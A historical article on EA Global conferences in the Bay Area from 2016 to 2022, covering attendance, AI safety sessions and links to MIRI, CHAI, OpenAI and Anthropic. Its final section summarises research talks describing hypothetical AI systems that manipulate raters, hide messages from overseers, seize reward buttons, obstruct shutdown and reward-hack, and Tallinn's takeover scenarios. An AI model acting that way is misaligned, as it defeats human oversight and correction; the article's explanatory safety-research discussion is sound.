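# EA Global in Berkeley and San Francisco, 2016 to 2022, and its part in AI safety

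## The conferences year by year, from the organisers' records

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series, which began in 2015. Local groups organise the separate EAGx conferences, with money and support from CEA, for a broader and more regional audience. Between 2016 and 2022, EA Global took place five times in the San Francisco Bay Area, once in Berkeley and four times in San Francisco.

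Much of the work on AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, also took place in the Bay Area. Four organisations there matter for this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, did mathematical research on AI alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley in August 2016, the same month that EA Global met on that campus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), most of CHAI's money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA and AI safety organisations in this period. OpenAI started in San Francisco at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit AI laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so it is relevant only to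 the last of these conferences.

*CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) sets out the reasoning that made room for AI in a movement many people knew for its advice on charitable giving. CEA wanted to work on whichever problems mattered most, regardless of where or when their victims lived or whether they were human. If future generations count, their number gives great weight to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Even a small reduction in such a risk could then outweigh a great deal of good done now, and people who think advanced AI might cause such a catastrophe can apply the argument to AI. CEA's "current best guess" was that improving the long-term future was likely to be the best way to help others, though it saw a good chance that it was wrong. It also thought this work needed very engaged people who could do full-time research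 or policy work, and it said it would concentrate on attracting and supporting them. The passage describes the sort of recruit an AI safety organisation would want, although it does not mention AI.

| Year | Dates | Venue | Expected | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5–7 August | UC Berkeley | 1,000 (target) | just over 1,000 |
| 2017 | 11–13 August | Innovation Hangar, San Francisco | at least 400–500 | over 1,600 across three conferences; no separate count |
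| 2018 | 8–10 June | Bespoke, San Francisco | no figure | tickets sold out; no count |
| 2019 | 21–23 June | Bespoke, San Francisco | no figure | around 500 |
| 2020 | 21–22 March | online, in place of San Francisco | no figure | 456 active profiles on the networking app |
| 2022 | 29–31 July | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | around 1,500 | no public count |

### Berkeley, 2016

The organisers of EA Global 2016 were wary of it looking like an AI conference. Elon Musk had taken part in a side event on AI at the 2015 conference, and the organisers had featured him in some of their marketing. Amy Labenz, the executive producer in 2016, wrote in *Review of EA Global 2016* that he became the face of the 2015 event, and that this "contributed heavily" to an unintended impression that the conference was about technology and AI risk. Her team did not prioritise famous speakers in 2016. Its three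 goals were to connect and coordinate people in the movement, to immerse them in EA ideas, and to encourage an intellectual community with some modesty about its own conclusions. The third goal was partly a response to complaints that earlier events had concentrated too much on specific causes.

CEA received 2,152 applications for a target of 1,000 places. Labenz reported that conversion was lower than expected, so the team pushed for more applications, sending emails that some recipients found too persistent, and let some attendees bring a friend, which she conceded made the standards inconsistent. The figures therefore do not imply that half the applicants were rejected. The standards were fairly loose, calling for altruistic, curious people with an analytic mindset and no history of disruptive behaviour.

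The budget came to about $250,000 without staff time and travel, or roughly $250 a head. Labenz estimated that tickets and sponsorship would cover all but $20,000 of it. Food was the largest item, at about $100 per person. Students got $100 off automatically and everyone who applied for financial aid received some. (For comparison, CEA's more recent conferences cost between $500 and $2,000 per person, with EA Global towards the upper end.)

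The organisers chose the Bay Area based on where EAs lived, the strength of local communities, the price of flights and the location of EA organisations' offices. A commenter on the review thought a city like Madison, Wisconsin, could host the event for a fraction of the price, even if CEA flew the Californians in. Labenz acknowledged the price difference but replied that attendees' travel time would probably outweigh the savings from a cheaper venue. The August date suited students and lowered vendors' prices, though she accepted that some Bay Area venture capitalists would be less likely to come. Working through a student group secured large discounts from the university, but it also brought bureaucratic hurdles that delayed the announcement by months. Labenz thought the late news of the location had probably kept a number of Europeans away.

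EA Global calls the 2016 Berkeley conference "EA Global: San Francisco 2016" in its post of the closing talk, *Will MacAskill* (2016). This could confuse anyone looking for the recordings, as there was no separate San Francisco edition that year.

### Smaller and more selective, 2017 to 2019

Surprisingly few people had travelled to Berkeley from elsewhere, and CEA concluded that several regional conferences would reach more people than one big one. In *Update on EA Global 2017* (2016), it announced conferences in Boston, the Bay Area and London, and expected at least 400 to 500 attendees at each. The Boston conference would cover new and speculative causes, and the London conference would focus on philosophical foundations. The Bay Area event would be a "summit" mainly for people who had been to EA Global before. It would be less curated than the others, with most sessions coming from the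 community in the style of an "unconference".

The summit met at the Innovation Hangar, almost certainly the exhibition hall of the Palace of Fine Arts, which went by that name as an events venue in those years. Attendees place the conference at the Palace, and the blog post *Two Different Events, Two Different Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes its writer spotting the drinks table from across "the hangar" at the opening reception. If the hangar was the Palace's exhibition hall, the 2022 conference returned to the same building.

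CEA gave no separate attendance figure for San Francisco, but it can be estimated from other figures. The three conferences drew over 1,600 people in total, as CEA reported at the end of the year, and London drew over 500 of them, according to the November issue of the EA Newsletter (2017). That leaves about 1,100 for Boston and San Francisco. San Francisco had more attendees than Boston, so it probably had more than 550. If Boston reached the 400 that CEA had expected as a minimum, San Francisco had no more than about 700. These estimates are rough because CEA gave both totals only as minimums.

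The theme of all three conferences was "Doing good together". After the San Francisco event, the September 2017 issue of the EA Newsletter explained that the early movement was so small that each member had to ask how to do the most good alone, but that a community of thousands should think of itself as a portfolio, in which people specialise according to comparative advantage and some take risks. On that view, some members can move into a narrow field like AI alignment without anyone having to argue that the rest should follow.

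For 2018, CEA dropped Boston, which had drawn the fewest applicants and attendees, and kept San Francisco and London. The San Francisco conference moved to Bespoke, an event space at 845 Market Street. According to *Save the dates for EA Global* (2018), the organisers wanted people who already had "a solid understanding of effective altruism" and were looking for new skills, harder problems or a new job. They steered newcomers towards EAGx. *CEA update, May 2018* (2018) reported that tickets had sold out by the start of May, and the June issue of the EA Newsletter (2018) confirms that the conference took place on 8 to 10 June. No attendance figure seems to be public.

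The 2019 conference used the same venue and nearly the same description. On the event page, *EA Global* (2019), CEA added people "farther advanced in their studies or careers" to those likely to benefit, and recommended that newcomers attend a local group's event before applying. That November, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2019) reported that an advisory board of about 25 people had given opinions on content, size and format. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* gives attendance as around 500 in San Francisco and around 560 in London.

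The Bay Area conference had shrunk by half in three years because CEA had split its audience between two continents and narrowed it to people who were already committed. The decline did not reflect waning interest, since the 2018 conference had sold out and the two conferences of 2019 together drew about as many people as the Berkeley conference had alone.

### How the conference works

The online schedule for EA Global 2016 in Berkeley sorts the sessions into talks, panels, question-and-answer sessions, workshops, discussion groups, introductory talks, social events and office hours. During office hours, an organisation's staff sat at a table and answered attendees' questions. Founders Pledge had table 10 in one of the university's ballrooms. The 2018 programme added whiteboard sessions, in which experts worked through a problem together in front of an audience.

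Attendees also held one-to-one meetings outside the programme. In 2016 the organisers mostly left these to chance, scheduling long breaks so that people could mingle. By 2022 attendees filled in a profile on Swapcard, a networking app, looked through other people's profiles, and booked meetings before they arrived. The organisers also circulated a spreadsheet with information on every attendee to help people decide whom to approach. In the attendee guide, EA Global (2022) warned that newcomers tend to be surprised by how much of the event is networking, and that many wish afterwards they had booked more meetings. It told attendees not to feel pressured to go to lots of sessions.

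CEA gave this advice partly because anyone could watch a main-stage talk on YouTube later, while a conversation with a possible employer or funder required both people to be in the building. It also believed that a tightly coordinated group could achieve much more than the same people working separately. In 2019, its stated aims for EA Global were to encourage connections and coordination, to support a good community culture, and to attract "money, talent, and influence" to the movement. None of these aims was to convey information. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 years of EA Global* (2025), Labenz recalled that after each conference she collected photos of people at the moment they got hired and notes on collaborations that began in a hallway. These are examples an organiser chose to collect, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happened.

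The surviving evidence also depends on the format. CEA filmed the two main stages in 2016 and the two theatres in 2022. Few records exist of what people said at the office-hours tables and in the one-to-one meetings, which CEA came to regard as the more valuable part.

### The cancelled conference of 2020

CEA had planned the next San Francisco conference for March 2020. Around the weekend of 1 March, it emailed attendees to say that the conference might still go ahead, and that it had appointed a board of advisors to help it decide whether to cancel or reschedule because of COVID-19. The email appears in *Will EA Global San Francisco be cancelled or rescheduled due to COVID-19?*, a Forum post about a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast was about a 60% chance of cancellation or rescheduling.

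Within days, CEA decided not to hold the conference that month. A local organiser already mentioned the decision on Wednesday 4 March in *All Bay Area EA events will be postponed until further notice*. San Francisco's health department was still advising event organisers not to cancel at the time. Judging by the summary in *EA Organization Updates February 2020* (2020), CEA's announcement at first left open whether the conference was postponed or cancelled.

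By the middle of the month CEA had planned an online replacement for 21 and 22 March. On its event page, *EA Global* (2020), it also promised more places at the London conference in the autumn and the next in-person San Francisco event in 2021. Anyone could watch the talks for free on a broadcast with a live host, from 10:30 am to 2:30 pm Pacific time on both days, and speakers took written questions on the EA Forum. Registered attendees could hold video meetings through an app called Grip. CEA later extended the meeting slots to 29 March, as it announced in *EA Global live broadcast*.

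*CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) counted 456 attendees who had activated a profile on the app. This figure covers people available for meetings and excludes those who only watched the broadcast, so it is not directly comparable with the previous year's 500. Attendees reported an average of 4.4 new connections, down from 7.2 in San Francisco in 2019. A "connection" meant someone in the community whom the respondent now felt able to contact, for example to ask a favour. CEA had organised the event with less than a month's notice, and it concluded that online conferences needed more interactive elements.

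The promise for 2021 was not kept. San Francisco instead hosted a picnic at Fort Mason on 11 July, with no formal talks and room for up to 200 vaccinated people under the rules then in force. CEA described it in *EA Picnic* (2021) as its first West Coast event since June 2019. The Bay Area went three years without an in-person EA Global, and Anthropic was founded during that gap.

### San Francisco again, 2022

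EA Global returned on 29 to 31 July 2022, at the Palace of Fine Arts. The organisers expected around 1,500 people, three times the attendance of 2019. That figure is a forecast from the guide they wrote before the event, and a final count does not seem to be public.

*EA Global* (2022), the call for applications, lists a default ticket price of £200, with a quarter off for early applicants, further discounts on request and travel money for some. CEA still selected attendees, but it urged anyone in doubt to apply. All attendees had to be vaccinated against COVID. They also had to register for each session in advance because demand was high. The organisers put up tents in the car park for catering and one-to-one meetings. Sessions ended at about six, but the organisers kept the building open and served food until ten so that people would stay and talk.

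The Bay Area conference moved to Oakland in 2023, and EA Global returned to San Francisco in February 2026, according to a copy of the event page in Longterm Wiki's *EA Global*.

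## AI safety in the programmes, and the ties to MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

### The Berkeley schedule

AI safety had a visible but fairly small place in the Berkeley programme. EA Global (2016) put its schedule on Sched, where attendees could save the sessions that interested them. Five attendees' saved schedules list 60 different sessions between them, not counting meals, and six were clearly about AI.

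| Time | Session | Speakers | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 12:00 | Office hours: MIRI | Rob Bensinger, Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares | Pauley Ballroom West |
| Saturday 2:20 pm | Using machine learning to address AI risk | Jessica Taylor (MIRI) | Bay View |
| Saturday 4:00 pm | Logical Induction: Progress in AI Alignment | Andrew Critch (MIRI) | Bay View |
| Saturday 5:40 pm | Suffering Focused AI Safety | Ruairí Donnelly, Lukas Gloor, Caspar Oesterheld (Foundational Research Institute) | Eshleman Hall |
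| Sunday 9:00 am | Risks and Benefits of Advanced AI | Riva-Melissa Tez, Dario Amodei, Daniel Dewey, Dileep George, Toby Ord, Max Tegmark | Zellerbach Hall |
| Sunday 11:00 am | Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Chris Olah | Senate Chambers |

One in ten is a rough figure because the five people may not have attended the sessions they saved, they chose according to their own interests, and there may have been AI sessions that none of them saved. A few other speakers may have touched on AI, such as Niel Bowerman on careers in existential risk and the economist Robin Hanson on predicting technology, but this is unclear from the titles.

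Animal welfare had about as many sessions as AI. EA Global gave Animal Charity Evaluators its own office hours and scheduled a panel on ending factory farming and a talk by Irene Pepperberg on the minds of grey parrots. On poverty, the philosopher Peter Singer spoke by remote link, followed by a panel, and another session covered the charity GiveDirectly's basic income experiment. Policy sessions included a talk by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

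The five schedules list nine sessions in Zellerbach Hall, the campus auditorium, and only one of them, the Sunday panel, was about AI. The other AI sessions were in smaller rooms or at a table. The session on suffering-focused AI safety started at the same time as Singer's talk and a panel on the replication crisis in science. This fits Labenz's account that the team did not want a second conference known for AI.

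Tegmark, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute sent four people to Berkeley, and its newsletter mentions Tegmark's "own talk" there. This may have been only his part of the panel, since a copy of the 75-minute panel recording, *Risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), is credited only to him.

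### The published talks of 2017 and 2018

For 2017, CEA had intended to put technology in Boston. In *Save the date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco*, it listed machine learning as a possible topic for Boston's technology track and said the San Francisco programme would focus on the EA community itself. AI nevertheless made up a larger share of the published San Francisco talks than of the Berkeley sessions. Of 30 conference talks that the EA Forum lists under 11 August 2017, five were about AI:

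- Owen Cotton-Barratt on what AI does and does not mean for effective altruism
- Daniel Dewey on Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI
- Katja Grace on AI safety
- "Working in AI", a panel with Jan Leike, Helen Toner, Malo Bourgon and Miles Brundage
- "Musings on AI", a panel with Michael Page, Dario Amodei, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Jan Leike and Owen Cotton-Barratt

Most of these titles do not name a city, and Boston also had AI talks that year, including Dafoe's (2017) on the international politics of AI. The main evidence for San Francisco is the date, 11 August, when the conference there opened. CEA must have assigned this date afterwards, because its EA Forum account for conference talks dates from December 2018. CEA also labels another talk from the same batch, Rönn's *Global challenges* (2017), as a San Francisco talk. The batch may include a few talks from elsewhere,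 but the five on AI very probably belong to San Francisco.

The following year's programme looks quite different, with AI in the title of only one of the 30 conference talks that the EA Forum has under 8 June 2018, the opening day. That talk was "The role of existing institutions in AI strategy", by Jade Leung and Seth Baum. Baum's movements suggest that it was given in San Francisco rather than London. According to the *June Newsletter* (2018) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, he took part in a workshop in San Francisco on 7 June and gave a seminar at CHAI on 11 June. The conference ran on the three days in between.

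A second session, EA Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, was mostly about AI, though its title doesn't say so. It was an on-stage interview with Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk. According to CEA's transcript, it took place in San Francisco. Including this session, two of the 30 published talks were about AI, compared with four on pandemics and biotechnology and at least six on animals. Speakers also discussed the long-term future in other sessions that weren't announced as being about AI, such as EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*.

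Technical research suits whiteboard sessions and office hours, which mostly went unrecorded, better than a main stage, so the fall from five talks to two does not show that interest in AI had dropped. Still, the low number is consistent with Garfinkel (2018), *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk given in London that autumn, which described work on AI risk as a "noteworthy but still fairly small portion" of what effective altruists did.

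### From 2019 to 2022

Some talks at the later conferences can be identified, but too few to estimate AI's share of the programmes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, spoke in 2019 about how his work fitted into the wider effort to make AI go well. His post with the slides, *AI alignment landscape*, identifies the event only as "EA Global 2019". The talk could have been in London, but San Francisco is more likely because he worked there. At the online conference of March 2020, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, reviewed recent research on alignment.

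The 2022 programme is harder to reconstruct than the 2016 one. The 2016 schedule was on an open website, and some of it is still there, but attendees in 2022 registered for sessions through the conference's own systems. Recordings from the two theatres may still make individual talks there fairly easy to trace.

The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Global* page lists Stuart Russell, Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky among past speakers. It covers every city and year, including 2015, so it does not show that Russell or Yudkowsky spoke at any of these Bay Area conferences.

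### MIRI and CHAI

MIRI's ties to the conferences are the easiest to document. It had three of the six AI sessions in Berkeley. In one of them, Critch introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, the month before MIRI published its paper on the subject. Bourgon, who had staffed the MIRI table in 2016, appeared in San Francisco in 2017 on the panel on working in AI, in a session about getting things done, and in a set of lightning talks. None of the 30 published titles from 2018 mentions MIRI.

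MIRI had its executive director, Soares, hold office hours, which were an obvious place to recruit. The schedule doesn't show whether he hired anyone as a result. MIRI's office was also in Berkeley, near the campus, so local attendees hardly needed a conference to meet its staff.

CHAI was at most a few weeks old when EA Global came to its university in 2016, and none of that year's sessions in the surviving schedules appears under its name. Its clearest link to the speaking programme is Shah's 2020 talk. Other links ran through people who moved between organisations. Critch was both a research fellow at MIRI and a visiting postdoc at CHAI by late 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* (2017), but the schedule listed his 2016 Berkeley talk under MIRI.

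Critch also worked with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit set up to help organisations working on existential risk. He had worked with Tallinn on his grants, and Tallinn pointed him out in the audience during a 2018 interview at EA Global. Tallinn said he had supported somewhere between ten and 20 organisations and projects over about ten years, usually starting with a small sum and giving more if the people proved productive. He was now using BERI to expand his giving. He could not easily give BERI more, because his money would then make up too much of its budget, and he said it might help if other donors joined him. The recordings rarely capture anything this close to fundraising.

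Effective altruists also promoted CHAI outside the conferences. CHAI (2018) reported that William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who gave the closing talk in Berkeley, had mentioned the centre in a TED talk. The TED talk would have reached far more people than a session at Bespoke, though presumably few of them could have worked at CHAI.

### OpenAI

Amodei was on the AI panels of both 2016 and 2017. When he appeared in Berkeley, he had recently left Google for OpenAI or was about to; the Future of Life Institute's newsletter for that month says he "now works with OpenAI". Christiano was at OpenAI by January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute's *BAI 2017* (2017) listed him with that affiliation at a conference in Asilomar, California. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) still placed him on OpenAI's safety team in September 2019. OpenAI therefore had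 a researcher on the programme in at least three of the five years from 2016 to 2020.

The best evidence of recruiting is an interview with Amodei that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released on 21 July 2017, three weeks before that year's conference opened. It covered how to train for a job at OpenAI or at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Wiblin (2017) wrote in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* that OpenAI had $1 billion at its disposal. People who had heard the interview could look for Amodei at the conference or go to its panel on working in AI. They could also apply without attending, and we cannot tell from the interview and the conference how many did.

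Several speakers later joined OpenAI's staff or board. Brundage, from the 2017 careers panel, was working there by February 2019, when he and two colleagues recorded 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. Leike, who had been at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in 2021. Toner and McCauley, who were on the "Musings on AI" panel with Amodei, both joined OpenAI's board and in November 2023 voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. The conference brought together people who would later matter at OpenAI, but their careers do not show that it led them there, since many of them already worked on AI and knew one another.

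Funding connected the same group. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. At that year's conference, Dewey (2017) explained how Open Philanthropy thought about the field in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He was the programme officer in charge of that work, so attendees who wanted a grant could hear directly from him what the largest funder was looking for. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in connection with the grant, gave a fireside chat at the same event.

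Dario Amodei led safety research at OpenAI and was also a scientific advisor to its funder, Open Philanthropy, according to a speaker biography in Amodei and Horvitz's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*. The June 2018 issue of the EA Newsletter announced a $5 million grant from Open Philanthropy to CEA, the conference organiser, in the same month that EA Global met at Bespoke. By then Open Philanthropy had funded CEA and the three AI organisations that existed at the time, MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI. Given this shared funding, one would expect an overlap in people at the conferences even if the conferences had done nothing to produce it.

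### Anthropic

Before the 2022 conference, EA Global's ties to Anthropic were through people who later founded or joined it. Amodei rose to vice president of research at OpenAI and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he co-founded Anthropic, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. Olah, who was at Google when he gave his Berkeley talk, also moved to OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. His talk shared its title with a paper on AI safety that he, Amodei and colleagues had written that summer, before either of them spoke at EA Global.

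Amanda Askell came to AI safety less directly. EA Global scheduled her in 2016 to speak on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes when the amount of value at stake is infinite, so a count of that year's AI sessions would not include her. Her session was at the same time as Critch's on logical induction. By January 2019 she had finished a doctorate on infinite ethics and was working on AI policy at OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019). She was also studying how to find and train people to judge debates between AI systems, for a proposed alignment method. She later joined Anthropic, where she became known for shaping the character of its Claude models.

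Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team before he left. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, rather than Anthropic. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Karnofsky joined in 2025.

Two of Anthropic's early investors had also appeared at these conferences. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. In 2018 he had said on stage in San Francisco that he supported "almost entirely nonprofits", because an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other. He was also sceptical of companies that hoped to turn fundamental AI research into a commercial advantage.

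The other was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom EA Global listed in 2016 for a session of lightning talks in Berkeley with Tee Barnett and Dave Doody. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX three years later and became one of the movement's most prominent donors. In April 2022 he led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, with most of the money coming from his own companies. EA Global returned to San Francisco three months later, and FTX collapsed that November. His Berkeley appearance came five years before Anthropic was founded, so it is evidence of a shared community rather than of a deal that began at a conference.

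Anthropic's leaders have since kept some distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. She is married to Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then. Her remark was about how she describes herself, and it does not conflict with her colleagues' long record of speaking at EA Global.

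## What the recorded AI safety talks argued

### Jessica Taylor's bounded tasks

Jessica Taylor's AI session in Berkeley is unusually well documented because she published a written version afterwards. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a research programme she was leading at MIRI to find out how to train a smarter-than-human AI system to carry out large, useful tasks.

Taylor made three assumptions. The first was that future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of the machine learning systems of 2016. The second was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably arrive within a couple of decades. The third was that building "task-directed" AGI would be a good idea, and that researchers could already make progress on it. She wasn't confident that all three were true, only that they deserved about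 as much attention as the most likely alternatives. Someone who doubted the second might still work on the case where AGI arrives soon, because it is more urgent.

A task-directed system pursues a fairly concrete objective, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. People would still have to check its plans and help it work out what counts as a good house, but the system would do most of the thinking. Taylor contrasted this with an AI whose goal is to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. She hoped task-directed systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, so that researchers could then work on the more ambitious kind under less time pressure.

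She imagined that existing systems simply kept getting higher scores on their training tasks, and described six problems that would then appear or get worse.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. If an AI writes stories and is rewarded according to a person's scores, it learns to write stories that the person will score highly, even if they aren't good. A system much smarter than the person could manipulate or coerce them. A less capable one could plagiarise, since copying a passage is easier than finding out where it came from. It could also hide a message in the text, which might take exponentially longer to detect than to insert. Taylor suggested training the system to produce a report with each story to help the person judge it. Following Paul Christiano, she called this the problem of informed oversight.

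Having the AI imitate a person might keep its strategies fairly normal. In Taylor's example, one program learns to draw like a human while a second tries to tell its pictures from human ones. But if the second program is less capable, the first could alter its pictures in very inhuman ways that are too subtle for the second to detect. How capable the second program has to be was an open question.

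Three of her problems involve a robot that makes sandwiches. If a person rates its work with a reward button, a capable enough robot earns the most reward by seizing the button and pressing it itself. Suppose researchers fix that, so that the robot's goal really is a sandwich in the room. Simply making one might work 99.9% of the time, but someone could switch the robot off first. The robot might raise its chances to 99.9999% by making that less likely, which gives it a reason to obstruct its operators. Taylor discussed penalising plans with a large impact on the world, and designing systems that stop looking for better plans once they have one that is good enough.

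Even a robot without those faults might make a toxic sandwich, or a tiny one, because both technically count as sandwiches. Image classifiers already had a similar weakness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had changed a picture of a panda very slightly, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Taylor tentatively suggested making systems conservative about unusual cases, though they would then reject some good sandwiches.

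### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Taylor's remaining problem was about a classifier that learns to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs. Those pictures don't settle whether a lion counts as a cat. She wanted the classifier to flag such cases and ask a person, and she explained an existing method for this, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning.

The method gives the learner a set of candidate models and assumes that one of them is true. For any picture, each model gives the probability that a person would label it a cat. When a new picture arrives, the learner can output a probability, but it fails if that probability is off by more than a fixed margin, ε. It can instead output "ambiguous" and receive a person's label. The learner has to avoid failing without outputting "ambiguous" too many times.

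Taylor illustrated this with four models that divided up points on a plane. The same idea works with cats. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that four candidate models make the following predictions:

| Model | House cat | Lion | Fox | Cat statue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

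The models' predictions for house cats match, so the learner outputs 0.95. Their predictions for the lion differ by 0.9, far more than ε, so the learner outputs "ambiguous" and a person labels the lion a cat. That label is 19 times as likely under B and D as under A and C. Even under A and C, a person would call a lion a cat one time in 20, so the label isn't conclusive. After a second lion gets the same label, the ratio is 361 to 1, and the learner can reasonably drop A and C. B and D still give different predictions for foxes, and a couple of "not a cat" labels for foxes would leave only B.

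The learner answers only when the remaining models' predictions agree to within ε. If the true model is among them, any of their predictions is close enough. Each time labels settle a disagreement, the learner can rule out at least one model, so with a small, finite set it soon has no more questions to ask. Taylor said the learner can also win with high probability when the candidates form a simple linear family.

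The guarantee fails if the true model isn't in the set. Suppose people don't count statues as cats, so the true probability for a cat statue is 0.05, but all four models give 0.95. Because the models agree, the learner doesn't ask, and its prediction is wrong. Taylor considered this one of the method's main problems, because the real universe won't be among hypotheses that have to "fit in your head". The method also works only for very simple kinds of models, which rules out the large neural networks she expected future AI to resemble.

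In her own research, Taylor tried to relax the assumption. The system starts with a prior, Q, which assigns a probability to every possible way of labelling the pictures. Q is wrong, and the correct prior, P, is unknown. Taylor assumed only that anything likely under P is also reasonably likely under Q, and asked whether the system could do almost as well as if it had known P. Early results suggested that it could in some cases, while avoiding catastrophic mistakes, but she hadn't finished the work. The system would still fail if Q assigned zero probability to the correct labelling.

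### The ideas behind Critch's and Olah's talks

Taylor ended by comparing her programme with two others, which Andrew Critch and Chris Olah discussed in their sessions that weekend. The papers behind those sessions set out the ideas, though either speaker may have covered only part of the material.

Critch spoke about logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. An AI might need such probabilities to predict what a program will do when the AI has no time to prove it. The paper *Logical Induction* treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

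For example, if the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for digits of pi that nobody has calculated yet, a trader could get rich by repeatedly selling those shares, because only about one in ten would pay out. To satisfy the criterion, the prices must settle near 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits. Critch and his co-authors, who included Taylor, found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use. Taylor explained that this kind of research doesn't depend on how engineers build the AI, whereas her own programme assumed something like machine learning.

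The paper behind Olah's session, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is the most practical of the three. Its authors looked for problems that researchers could study with the methods of 2016, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one.
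- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what to throw away without asking its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Most of these have a counterpart on Taylor's list. She thought that when fairly independent approaches reach similar conclusions, researchers can be more confident that they are on the right track. But these approaches weren't very independent, since Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and Taylor had taken the problem of informed oversight from him.

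Oversight has since become its own research field. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, has a "scalable oversight" category for cases where people can't practically judge an AI's output directly. Taylor's story writer is such a case. Logical induction has remained a theoretical result.

### Jaan Tallinn's second scenario

Tallinn's 2018 interview was less technical and more about how AI might cause a disaster. According to EA Global's transcript, he was first persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself, and the improved version does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea in 1965, and Tallinn came across it in Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts. Tallinn still thought this process could begin with a laboratory accident and end with a system that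 nobody could turn off.

By 2018 Tallinn also took seriously a slower scenario, in which deep learning might produce systems at or above human level that still could not understand their own workings. There would then be no immediate danger of a sudden takeoff in a laboratory, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet, and the world could become unstable. He found this scenario plausible, though messier and less clearly defined than the original one.

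He approached such arguments as a programmer, looking for a bug, and if he couldn't find one, he gave the argument some probability. This kept him open to new ideas, but in a field with so little data, an argument can pass that test and still be wrong. He admitted that he missed having "one fairly crisp idea" of the danger, and he was funding a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing hypotheses.

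His preference for nonprofits also came from computer science, where a system with two targets won't do very well on either. To explain his doubts about AGI companies, he imagined a start-up that planned to do fundamental physics and then profit from the results. He said this would sound silly, but that AGI companies made much the same pitch, and that it "almost never works". His prediction has held up poorly, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both built large businesses on their own research, but their success doesn't refute his point about the trade-off between profit and doing good.

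The interviewer also asked what people could now say about AI in public. Tallinn thought that some version of AI safety had become an acceptable topic, but that in "respectable" settings, where people mostly care about what others think of them, the weirdest thing one could mention was technological unemployment. He wanted to widen the discussion by presenting AI as an environmental risk. He argued that a change of a hundred degrees is tiny on an astronomical scale but would kill everyone within minutes, and that an AI would have no reason of its own to keep the planet at a temperature that suits humans.

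He also saw a diplomatic advantage in this. The AI principles agreed at Asilomar the year before included one on human rights, which he thought might keep Chinese signatories away, whereas every country needs a habitable planet. The weakness of the approach is that listeners must first believe AI could become powerful enough to change the Earth's climate, and respectable audiences found that sort of claim too strange.

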